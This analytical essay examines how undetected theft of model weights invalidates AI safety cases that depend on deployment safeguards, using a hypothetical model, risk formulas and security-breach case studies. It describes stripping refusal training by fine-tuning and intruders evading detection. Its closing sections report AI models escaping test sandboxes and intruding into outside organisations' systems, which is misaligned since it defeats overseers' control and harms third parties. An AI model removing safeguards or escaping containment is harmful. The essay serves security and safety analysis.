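# Undetected theft of AI model weights and the safety cases that depend on their secrecy

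## What is a safety case, and why can it depend on the weights staying secret?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and weight theft means copying them without authorisation. Copying leaves the original in place and the service running, so the developer may never learn that a second copy exists. When developers offer their most capable models to the public, they keep the weights on their own servers, let customers reach the model only through an interface, and build filters, monitoring and account controls around that interface. Much of the argument that such a model is safe depends on these measures, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

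### Safety cases

A safety case is the formal version of such an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting ("frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). The paper divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, for instance that its yearly chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objectives. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, which for an AI model include who can access it and how. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer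 persuades them otherwise.

Safety cases originated in energy, petrochemicals and transport. Regulators in those industries had long relied on fixed design rules, and after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s critics objected that the rules gave companies no reason to assess the safety of a system as a whole. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, a regulator now has to approve the safety case before it grants a licence. Aviation uses safety cases too, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also lists healthcare and high-rise buildings. Some critics think safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. The evidence is particularly hard for outsiders to check in AI. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, criticises developers for measuring safety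 privately, against standards they set themselves.

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument: the developer tests the model and concludes that it could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. This argument fails if the tests show that the model has the dangerous capability, or if they are inconclusive. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. For such models, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep any dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

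Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out what such an argument might look like for a hypothetical assistant. Suppose a developer has built one and calls it Model M. Tests show that M, with its safeguards off, would give real help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic. A novice here is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Fitted to M, the main claims run as follows:

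- **C0:** M does not raise the risk of such an attack above a set threshold.
- **C1:** Helping novices along this route is the only way in which M could raise the risk that far.
- **C2:** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from this route stays below the threshold.
- **C3:** The safeguards will stay in place, and go on working, for as long as M is deployed.

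Most of the work goes into C2. The developer hires a red team, people whose job is to get round the safeguards, gives them a set of harmful requests and records how long they take to obtain useful answers. Clymer and colleagues then turn that time into an estimate of risk. If a novice needs answers to *r* harmful requests and makes *Q* of them a day, then

time needed = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

where *E*(*r*) is the total time the novice spends evading safeguards. To take invented figures, 100 requests at ten a day would occupy a novice for ten days on an unprotected model. If evasion costs another 60 days, the same help takes 70, and the model gives that novice the chance of success after 70 days that an unprotected user would have had after ten. Fewer people will persist for 70 days, so fewer attempts succeed. The safeguards reduce the risk entirely through *E*(*r*); what M could tell a determined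 user is the same with them or without them.

C3 gets much less support. As evidence for it, Clymer and colleagues offer the developer's procedural commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. C3 is a premise, a statement the rest of the argument relies on, and it includes the unstated assumption that nobody else has the weights.

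### What the weights are worth to whoever holds them

A model's weights are very large tables of numbers. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, estimated that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, says developers mostly store them in specialised data centres, but sometimes still keep them on researchers' own machines.

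Those terabytes hold the result of everything the developer spent on training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data. Reproducing the weights would take all of that again, plus the algorithmic improvements used in training. Someone who copies them needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 750 words. They also need the architecture, the layout the numbers fit into. RAND regards this as harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from their structure.

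These are 2024 estimates for models that newer ones have long overtaken, and a thief with a few rented chips would run the model less efficiently than a large provider. But the gap between the two costs is so wide that neither point changes the conclusion that someone who has the weights can use the model almost as if they had trained it.

Stolen weights don't give a thief everything needed to build the next model. Training data, source code and research methods are separate targets, and Thiergart treats the theft of algorithmic secrets as a distinct danger because a few lines of code can speed up a rival's research. This hardly matters for Model M, because a would-be attacker wants answers from M and has no use for a successor.

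### Safeguards outside the weights and inside them

Most of the safeguards in M's safety case are programs and procedures that operate on the developer's servers, separate from the model itself.

| Safeguard | What it does in the service | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Separate classifiers check each request and each answer, block the harmful ones and log the incident | Outside the weights |
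| Monitoring and bans | Repeated suspicious requests lead to suspension, then a ban, and in serious cases a report to the authorities | Outside |
| Identity checks | A banned user has difficulty opening a new account | Outside |
| Usage limits | One customer can send only so many requests | Outside |
| Patching | The developer retrains both the model and the filters on newly found evasion methods, every 24 hours in the example of Clymer and colleagues | Both |
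| Refusal training | The model itself learns to decline harmful requests | Inside |

A person who runs a copy of M on their own machines escapes the outside safeguards without any skill or effort, because nothing obliges them to run the filters. The developer has no account to ban and no logs to read. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: monitor usage, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. None of these measures works on a copy that someone else holds, and patches to the hosted model don't reach it.

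Toh and Jain are writing about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also concludes that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are published. A thief is in the same technical position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Research on open-weight models is therefore the best public evidence of what a thief could do, and the main evidence on the one safeguard that is copied along with the weights.

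Refusal training adjusts a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests, but it doesn't reliably erase the knowledge needed to answer them. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can reverse the adjustment. Toh and Jain recount that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on about a thousand harmless examples cut the safety scores of a range of open models by more than 60% on average. In the test that varied the number of examples, the effect levelled off at about a thousand.

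A developer that keeps its weights secret can control how others fine-tune the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning, with no hostile purpose, made open models less safe. When the same researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on two datasets through the company's paid interface, the resulting models were on average slightly safer than the original, though the estimates varied a good deal. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI had built guardrails into the process. They could not see what happens behind the interface, but its log showed a safety evaluation. Such guardrails can fail. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning interface, but they point out that, unlike with open weights, the provider can detect this and revoke the result.

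The removal figures track safety scores, which measure how readily a model complies, so a lower score does not mean the model has become better at biology. That is little comfort with M, because tests have already found that it has the skill. The figures also come from open models, since outsiders cannot freely retrain the leading closed ones. Applying them to a stolen M is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one unless M's developer used a training method meant to resist removal.

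*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) separates deployment mitigations, which make misuse of a running system less likely, from security mitigations, which make it less likely that the weights leave the company. Security mitigations matter for misuse because an attacker who gets the weights can often remove the deployment mitigations by fine-tuning. *E*(*r*) in the formula above then shrinks to the one-off effort of setting up the model and removing its refusals, and it no longer grows with the number of requests.

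### Two kinds of claim

A developer can therefore make two quite different statements about Model M:

- *No one, whatever they do to M, can get meaningful help from it in making a pandemic pathogen.*
- *No novice who uses M through our service can get enough help from it to push the risk above the threshold.*

The first is a weights-level claim, which holds no matter who runs the model or how they set it up. The second is a deployment-specific claim, which holds only while M runs under the developer's own safeguards. M's developer cannot honestly make the first claim because its own tests contradict it, so its safety case depends on the second. Although theft invalidates only some deployment-specific claims, all of them need a further argument that the weights have not been stolen.

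Claims about a model are easiest to confuse with claims about its deployment when they involve refusal training. A claim that relies on refusals is deployment-specific, even though the refusals reside in the weights. "M refuses to discuss this" is true only of the weights as the developer left them, and an afternoon of further training might make it false.

Inability arguments come much closer to being about the weights themselves, provided that the tests allowed for what a hostile owner might do. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for extra training, with the amount set relative to the computing power used in the original run. It requires a new safety case once anyone exceeds that margin. Testing M only by asking it questions and recording its refusals would not support any claim about a copy.

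Government testers already make this distinction. When British and American agencies compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with closed American models, they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the scores better reflect the model a thief would have than the one a customer gets.

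### RAND's security levels

RAND also produced a common scale for how hard weights are to steal. Its five security levels rank defences by the attackers they should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals who attack opportunistically. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 should stop the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, but RAND judged in 2024 that reaching it was not yet possible. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, guessed informally in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but that estimate is now more than a year old.

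Applying the scale to Model M shows a problem with C3. In M's safety case, the person who does the harm is a novice with under $30,000, whom SL1 or SL2 would probably keep out. But a syndicate or an intelligence service could steal the weights and then sell, leak or lose them, and the novice would only have to download a file.

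## What becomes false when a copy is stolen, and what stays true?

Suppose a criminal group copies Model M's weights tonight. Tomorrow the official service will answer customers as it did today, behind the same filters, and most statements in M's safety case will still be true. To tell which statements become false, we need a fuller version of the case than C0 to C3, one that states the hidden assumption in C3.

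### Model M's safety case, claim by claim

| Claim | After a theft |
|---|---|
| 1. With its safeguards off, M gives a novice real help towards a pandemic pathogen. | Still true, of both copies |
| 2. Helping novices along this route is the only way M could push the risk above the threshold (C1). | True on the day of the theft, but further training by the thief could make it false |
| 3. On the official service, a novice loses so much time to the safeguards that few attempts succeed (part of C2). | Still true, but beside the point for anyone who has the copy |
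| 4. When someone finds a new way round the safeguards, the developer repairs them or restricts access within a month (the rest of C2). | Still true, but beside the point for anyone who has the copy |
| 5. Nobody can run M without the safeguards (C3, with its hidden assumption written out). | False |
| 6. M does not raise the risk of an attack above the threshold (C0). | Unsupported, and possibly false |

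Claim 1 survives because the copy contains the same numbers as the original.

Claim 2 comes from experts who looked at M's test results and judged that, for the model as it stood, no other route to harm would reach the threshold. A thief with specialist data and enough computing power could keep training the copy, and after some months it might offer a route to harm that M did not.

Claims 3 and 4 together make up C2, a conditional claim about what happens if the safeguards stay in place. C2 can remain true after the safeguards are gone, but it is then no use for showing that the model is safe. The red team's results remain good evidence about the official service, but they have no bearing on someone who runs the stolen file on a rented server.

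Claim 5 becomes false as soon as somebody outside the company has a working copy. Without it, the developer can no longer infer claim 6 from claims 3 and 4. Claim 6 may still be true, since a thief might never use the file. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) defines defeaters as arguments or evidence that challenge claims in an assurance case, the broader category that includes safety cases. A theft of M's weights is a defeater for claim 6 because it removes the developer's reason for believing the claim.

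Whether claim 6 is actually false depends on who ends up with the copy. Clymer and colleagues estimate yearly harm by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the average chance that an attempt succeeds and the expected damage from a success. The harm that M adds is the difference between the total with M and the total without it. In their model every novice has to go through the official service. A small extension covers theft. Let *q* be the share of attempts in which the novice uses the stolen copy. Then, ignoring the time it takes to set the copy up,

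added harm = (1 − *q*) × *U*₁ + *q* × *U*₀

where *U*₁ is the harm M would add if every novice used the guarded service, and *U*₀ is the harm it would add if every novice had M without safeguards. To take invented figures again, put the threshold at 1, *U*₁ at 0.2 and *U*₀ at 5. The total passes the threshold once about one attempt in six uses the copy.

If an intelligence service steals M and keeps the file to itself, *q* stays at zero and claim 6 remains true by luck. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes a worse outcome, in which a thief strips out the safeguards and redistributes the model widely. That would push *q* towards one. The formula probably understates the harm in that case, because it keeps Clymer and colleagues' assumption that the number of attempts a year is fixed, and a freely available M might attract people who would not otherwise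 have tried. The formula also leaves out anything the intelligence service does with M itself, since M's safety case covers only novices. The developer can estimate *U*₁ and *U*₀ from its own tests, but it cannot measure *q*.

### A safety case about "our service"

M's developer could narrow claim 6 to novices who use M *through the developer's own service*, and then no theft could falsify it. The usual definitions of a safety case allow this. The British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", and the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* refers to safety "in a given context". The restriction does little harm in older industries, because nobody can quickly copy a nuclear power station and run the copy elsewhere.

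A minister or regulator who reads the case wants to know whether M endangers anyone, and can no longer learn that from the narrow claim. Similarly, a pharmacy may dispense morphine impeccably while ampoules stolen from its storeroom are sold on the street. Its dispensing record is accurate but doesn't show how much morphine is reaching addicts. The pharmacist can at least discover the theft by counting the stock, whereas copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing.

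There is still a reasonable argument for keeping the scope narrow. Keeping intruders out takes different skills from testing filters, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. It might therefore write one document about the safety of its service and another assessing its security against RAND's levels. This works only if someone considers the two together. Suppose the first concludes that the service is safe for the public, and the second that the company can keep out criminal syndicates. Neither covers what happens if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and later loses them, but someone who read both could easily assume that one of them did.

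The gap also matters because whoever ends up with the copy may use it less responsibly than the developer would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

Keeping M off the market would not protect it from theft either. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November 2026, Mills (2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources about models that developers have never offered to anyone. According to *'Stop training new models'*, Business Today's summary of that reporting, these models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and Anthropic is said to have delayed the first stage of training for a recent model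 to strengthen its security. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). The story was mostly about models that their developers struggle to control, but the remark also applies to theft.

A developer can argue that an unreleased model won't be misused simply because outsiders can't reach it. A theft makes that claim false, and the developer may have little else to support its argument. It may not have built filters, because it never meant the model to have customers, and it may not have finished training the model to refuse harmful requests.

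### Theft compared with a jailbreak, a failed filter and a harmful update

Safety cases for hosted models already allow for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. They also allow for filters that fail and updates that accidentally make a model more dangerous.

| Failure | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer reverse it? | Does the developer keep control? |
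|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Often, through logs, paid reports from the public and its own red team | Yes, by patching or restricting access, though answers already given stay out | Yes |
| Failed filter | Usually, by testing the filter or going back over the logs | Yes, by repairing or replacing it | Yes |
| Harmful update | Usually, by running the safety tests again | Yes, by restoring the earlier version | Yes |
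| Weight theft | Only if the copying leaves a trace and someone notices it | No | Only over the original |

Clymer and colleagues simulate a worst case in which a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, appears partway through the deployment. From then on, M behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices who were partway through an attempt speed up, and new ones have the jailbroken model's help from the start. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has committed to responding within one month, so it has time to patch the jailbreak or, if that fails, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call their simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three months should not be taken as a forecast. They also concede that the approach fails for harms that take only a few days.

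Theft would start the same climb in risk on the day the copy reached novices, because a person with an unguarded M gets the same answers as a person with a perfect jailbreak. After a theft, though, restricting M at the end of the developer's month would not help, because the thief and the thief's customers would still have it even if the developer withdrew it from sale. In the simulation, risk levels off at a new, higher rate if nobody intervenes, and after a theft it would presumably stay there.

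A jailbreak can also go unnoticed, and someone who keeps one secret might use it for weeks. But their requests still pass through the developer's servers, and if the developer keeps its logs, it can search them later with a better classifier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a closed system that Anthropic oversees, and Anthropic would have had no requests to search if those people had used a stolen copy.

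### Stolen or not, noticed or not

Whether a theft has happened and whether the developer thinks one has happened are separate matters, and together they give four situations.

| | The developer notices nothing | The developer concludes there was a theft |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has stolen the weights** | The case is sound and stays in force | A false alarm: the developer suspends or re-examines a sound case |
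| **Somebody has stolen the weights** | Claim 5 is false and the case stays in force | Claim 5 is false, and the developer can withdraw or rewrite the case |

A false alarm costs money and may interrupt service for some weeks, but it leaves nobody relying on a false claim. A theft that the developer notices may still do enormous harm, since noticing it doesn't bring the copy back. But the developer can stop telling regulators and customers that claim 6 has support, and warn the people who would have to deal with an attack.

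A safety case that a theft has made false stays in force only if the developer misses the theft. In this situation, called silent invalidation, the case has lost a premise, but everything the developer can observe is the same as if nothing had been stolen. Regulators keep relying on claim 6, and so does the developer when it decides how capable to make the next model.

The table assumes that a developer who notices a theft acts on it. A company that found out and kept quiet would leave everyone else relying on a safety case it knew was false.

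A developer's situation can also change as an investigation goes on. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Chinese-language report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). An updated notice in November disclosed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second intrusion on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. Neither account makes clear which intrusion exposed the weights, and an incomplete set may be useless to a thief. But for days or weeks, any customer who assumed those weights were secret was relying on a false premise,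 and depended on another company's investigators to find out.

### How written safety cases treat the premise

Some published safety cases state the premise openly. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) consider models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. One argument they sketch relies on control measures, such as monitoring, that should prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it. Under the heading "AI system is secured from tampering and theft", they state the assumption that these measures are in use at all times. They write that a major way for this assumption to fail is for someone to steal or publish the weights, or the key insights needed to reproduce the system, because the system could then run again without enough control. Their assumption is broader than claim 5, since stolen insights could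 yield a second model even if the weights stayed secret.

Balesni and colleagues also set a standard for the premise: security has to match the interest that adversaries, including nation states and both human and AI insiders, take in the system. The premise currently looks weak by that standard. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which is too low to stop the leading state-sponsored groups. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Balesni and colleagues offer no way for a developer to discover that the premise has already failed.

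*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, presents an example by Clymer and colleagues that does not mention weight theft. The example's closest claim, C3, is a judgement about outsiders who might remove the safeguards. But a thief doesn't have to remove them. The safeguards on the official service would keep working, so C3 as worded would still be true after a theft. C0 would then follow only if "the AI assistant" meant the hosted service alone, which is the scope problem again.

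In fairness, the outline covers only safeguards on a hosted assistant, and it requires developers to revisit a safety case's assumptions for as long as the case is in use. The omission matters more for a company that adopts the outline as a template for a real model.

Such omissions are a familiar problem in safety engineering. *CoDefeater* explains that finding defeaters takes expert judgement, experience and creativity. An expert on filters, for example, may not think about theft. Gohar and Lutz tested whether language models could help, and in early results on two systems the models found both known and new defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that defects in assurance cases can create unwarranted confidence, and notes that earlier work partly links several aviation incidents to such defects.

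*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a team two ways to handle a defeater it has identified. The team can refute the defeater with evidence and drop it from the assessment, or sustain the defeater, in which case the team must change the argument or the system. Undetected theft fits neither option well. To refute it, M's developer would need evidence that nobody has copied the weights, and a month without signs of theft is weak evidence of that. To sustain it, the developer would need to discover the theft. Until the developer can do one or the other, the defeater stays open, and the developer must decide whether to keep using an argument it can neither confirm nor reject.

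*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that teams write down, for each defeater, why they included or dismissed it, what they assumed in doing so and how badly it would damage the argument, so that reviewers can reassess it when circumstances change. M's card might read:

- **Defeater:** someone outside the company has the weights.
- **Reason for dismissing it:** the security team has seen no sign of a theft.
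- **Assumption:** a theft would have left signs, and the team would have recognised them.
- **Severity:** claim 5 becomes false and claim 6 loses its support.

Even this short card would draw a reviewer's attention to the assumption, which is missing from Clymer and colleagues' outline. But it would still be unclear when to reassess, because an undetected theft changes nothing that the developer or reviewer can see.

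## How often do thefts and intrusions go unnoticed?

M's defeater card assumes that the security team would have seen signs of a theft. Nobody can count unnoticed thefts, so the evidence on this assumption is indirect, and most of it comes from break-ins aimed at something other than weights.

### The public record on weights

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. Both statements can be true if Bengio and colleagues meant break-ins, because both of RAND's cases seem to have started with someone who had received the weights legitimately.

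One case was Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared on the open internet in March 2023. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, says Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. As he understands it, one of the recipients posted a copy. He doesn't regard the leak as a major security event, because Meta wasn't treating the weights as something it had to guard. Meta later released the weights of newer Llama models itself, according to VentureBeat. The other case was a model from the French company Mistral that an anonymous user posted in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had shared fairly freely, which may be why RAND wrote "arguably".

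Whether a leak counts as a theft matters little to a safety case, since claim 5 would be false either way. Both leaks became known because somebody published the copy, so neither company's security team had to notice anything. An intelligence service that wanted a leading model for its own use would have strong reason to keep its copy secret.

The closest case since December 2025 is probably the breach at Fireworks AI, which exposed some customers' incomplete weights.

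A quiet theft enters the public record only if the victim notices and confirms it, and the victim or someone else then discloses it. Companies have reasons not to disclose. Nevo, discussing another large breach, says private firms often play down their losses and governments tend to classify them. If each of the three steps had a one-half chance of happening, one theft in eight would become public, and three separate thefts would leave the record empty about two times in three. The real chances are unknown, but they would all have to be high for an empty record to be reassuring. There have also been few opportunities for theft, because only a handful of companies hold leading models and their weights have been worth stealing for only a few years.

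The record is better evidence about open publication, because if someone had publicly posted the complete weights of a leading closed model, users would have recognised them quickly, as they did with LLaMA. This is some comfort for Model M, because the novices in its safety case could most easily get a copy from a public download. But the record doesn't rule out a private sale, or a thief who is keeping the file for later.

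### How long intruders stay hidden

Better statistics exist for intrusions in general. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the time an intruder spent inside a network before being discovered, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outside organisation told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in 14%.

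Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker. A weight thief has no such motive to reveal the theft. Excluding the cases in which the attacker made contact, outsiders still discovered about two in five of the rest.

Most of these intruders also move faster than a weight thief would need to. The median dwell time, or time inside before detection, was 122 days both in espionage cases and in cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These two groups resemble the attackers that RAND's higher security levels are meant to stop.

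Some espionage groups stay much longer. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to return to a system at will. *Google warns of Brickstorm backdoor targeting U.S. legal and tech sectors* (Paganini, September 2025) reported that Mandiant had linked it to a group with ties to China, whose targets included law firms, software providers and technology companies. Intrusions that used it lasted 393 days on average. This is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians. Even so, the typical victim must have had the intruder inside for far longer than a fortnight.

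Victims also lose evidence of what happened when an intruder goes unnoticed for a long time. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim that discovers an intruder on day 393 lost its record of the break-in about ten months earlier. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that the group put the backdoor on network devices that have little storage and can't run ordinary security software, so investigators find few traces. Some intruders also wipe logs. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and disclose it, because it cannot show what the intruder took. So a developer can discover an intruder and still not know whether anyone copied the weights.

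Google expected more victims to come forward and, according to Gizmodo, warned that companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years. By then, investigators had identified the malware and could tell others what to look for, but they still thought many victims were unaware of it.

The SolarWinds breach, which began in 2019, followed the same pattern. Nevo recounts how a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the group chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments. It had access for about 14 months before FireEye, a security firm that was also a victim, noticed suspicious activity. Once investigators knew what the malware looked like, they found it in many other networks.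 Several victims employed some of the best security staff in the world, but nearly all the victims learned of the breach because FireEye had spotted it.

All these figures are biased because they include only discovered intrusions. If ten companies suffer a break-in, and six find out within a fortnight while four never do, the published median will be a fortnight or less. The median therefore doesn't show how often intrusions go undiscovered. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of long-running espionage and North Korean cases it handled in 2025. Intruders may have become better at hiding, but victims could equally have become better at finding long-running intrusions.

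Other differences may mean that the figures overstate the risk to AI developers. Mandiant's cases come from many industries, and most victims probably guarded their networks less carefully than a leading AI company guards its weights. RAND notes that the weights of leading models are so large that unauthorised copying should be easier to monitor than the theft of emails or documents. How much easier depends on what the developer monitors. The dwell-time figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating the chance that a weight theft goes unnoticed, but they show that a capable intruder can remain inside a well-run company for months.

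### Microsoft's signing key and Google's files

A signing key is more like model weights than most stolen data is, because it is a secret file that works for whoever holds it. In 2023 a group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, turned out to have one of Microsoft's signing keys. The group used it to forge credentials that Microsoft's email service accepted, and read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, published its review of the case in 2024.

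In June 2023, about a month after the group started reading mail, the US State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mailboxes and told Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion. They caught it because they had written their own alert and the department paid for a more expensive version of the service that included detailed logs. Victims on cheaper plans did not have those logs.

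In September 2023 Microsoft said that Storm-0558 had probably obtained the key because a technical error had left a copy where an intruder could reach it. In March 2024 it corrected this account because it had not found that copy. The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, so the theft might have gone unnoticed for years.

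Microsoft learned of the theft only because Storm-0558 used the key. Every forged login went through Microsoft's servers and left an entry that a customer with the right logs could read. If the group had been able to use the key without touching Microsoft's systems, the State Department would probably have found nothing. Running stolen weights leaves no such entries, because a thief can run them without touching the developer's systems.

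Linwei Ding stole confidential files from Google while working there as a software engineer. According to the US indictment, he began copying files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in data centres. Google had given him access to its network, so there was no break-in to set off an alarm.

Google noticed in December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying that he had deleted the material. He did not mention the earlier copying. Google did not search its records of his past activity until the end of that month, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The search showed that he had been copying files since 2022. Mint reports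 that a court convicted him in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI work and giving it to China.

Google discovered the copying about 19 months after it began. It had caught one upload earlier, but its first inquiry ended with the employee's assurances, and it didn't discover the larger theft for several more weeks. Because Google had kept its logs, it could then reconstruct what he had copied, which the BRICKSTORM victims often couldn't do. Files of this kind are far smaller than a set of weights, so the case is a better guide to how an insider behaves than to how easily someone could remove terabytes.

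### AI companies in 2026

Several intrusions in 2026 involved the leading AI developers, either as victims or because their own models carried out the intrusion. None is known to have reached model weights, but they provide some recent evidence of how these companies discover such incidents.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. By the following day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. The earliest dated from April.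 Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, and neither the company nor its testing partner knew that this was untrue.

Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations, and both had also missed the activity. One of the three was a security company. In that company's incident, an automated system at a public software registry removed a malicious file after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

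Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reporting for Bloomberg, quote Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, as saying that Anthropic found the intrusions "because they started looking for them". This is troubling for a developer that takes a lack of detected thefts as evidence that none occurred. Anthropic had a written record of every step its models took, which no company has for a human burglar, but nobody read the relevant parts for about three months. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing them more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

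The OpenAI and Anthropic models were not trying to hide. According to Gallagher and colleagues, the Cloud Security Alliance found that OpenAI's agents moved quickly but made obvious mistakes, such as running commands that served no purpose. Anthropic's models used basic techniques. A careful human spy would presumably be harder to spot.

The comparison with weight theft has limits. Anthropic ran these tests on dedicated machines without access to its sensitive internal systems, and it says Claude did not copy itself out in any of the cases. The company had little reason to watch a test environment as closely as the servers that hold its weights. Once it did look, it found the three incidents in about a day. In a later and much wider check, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. By then it knew of four incidents, and it found no others that were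 as severe or worse. Complete records make a late search possible, which gives some protection against incidents going unnoticed forever.

Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos had more reason to avoid attention. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on a Bloomberg report from April 2026, describes how a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access and shared it with a small group. The group reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. The safeguards in Model M's safety case would have difficulty detecting such users, because filters and monitoring look for harmful requests and these were harmless. However, the group used the model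 on systems where Anthropic could cut off its access, and never needed the weights.

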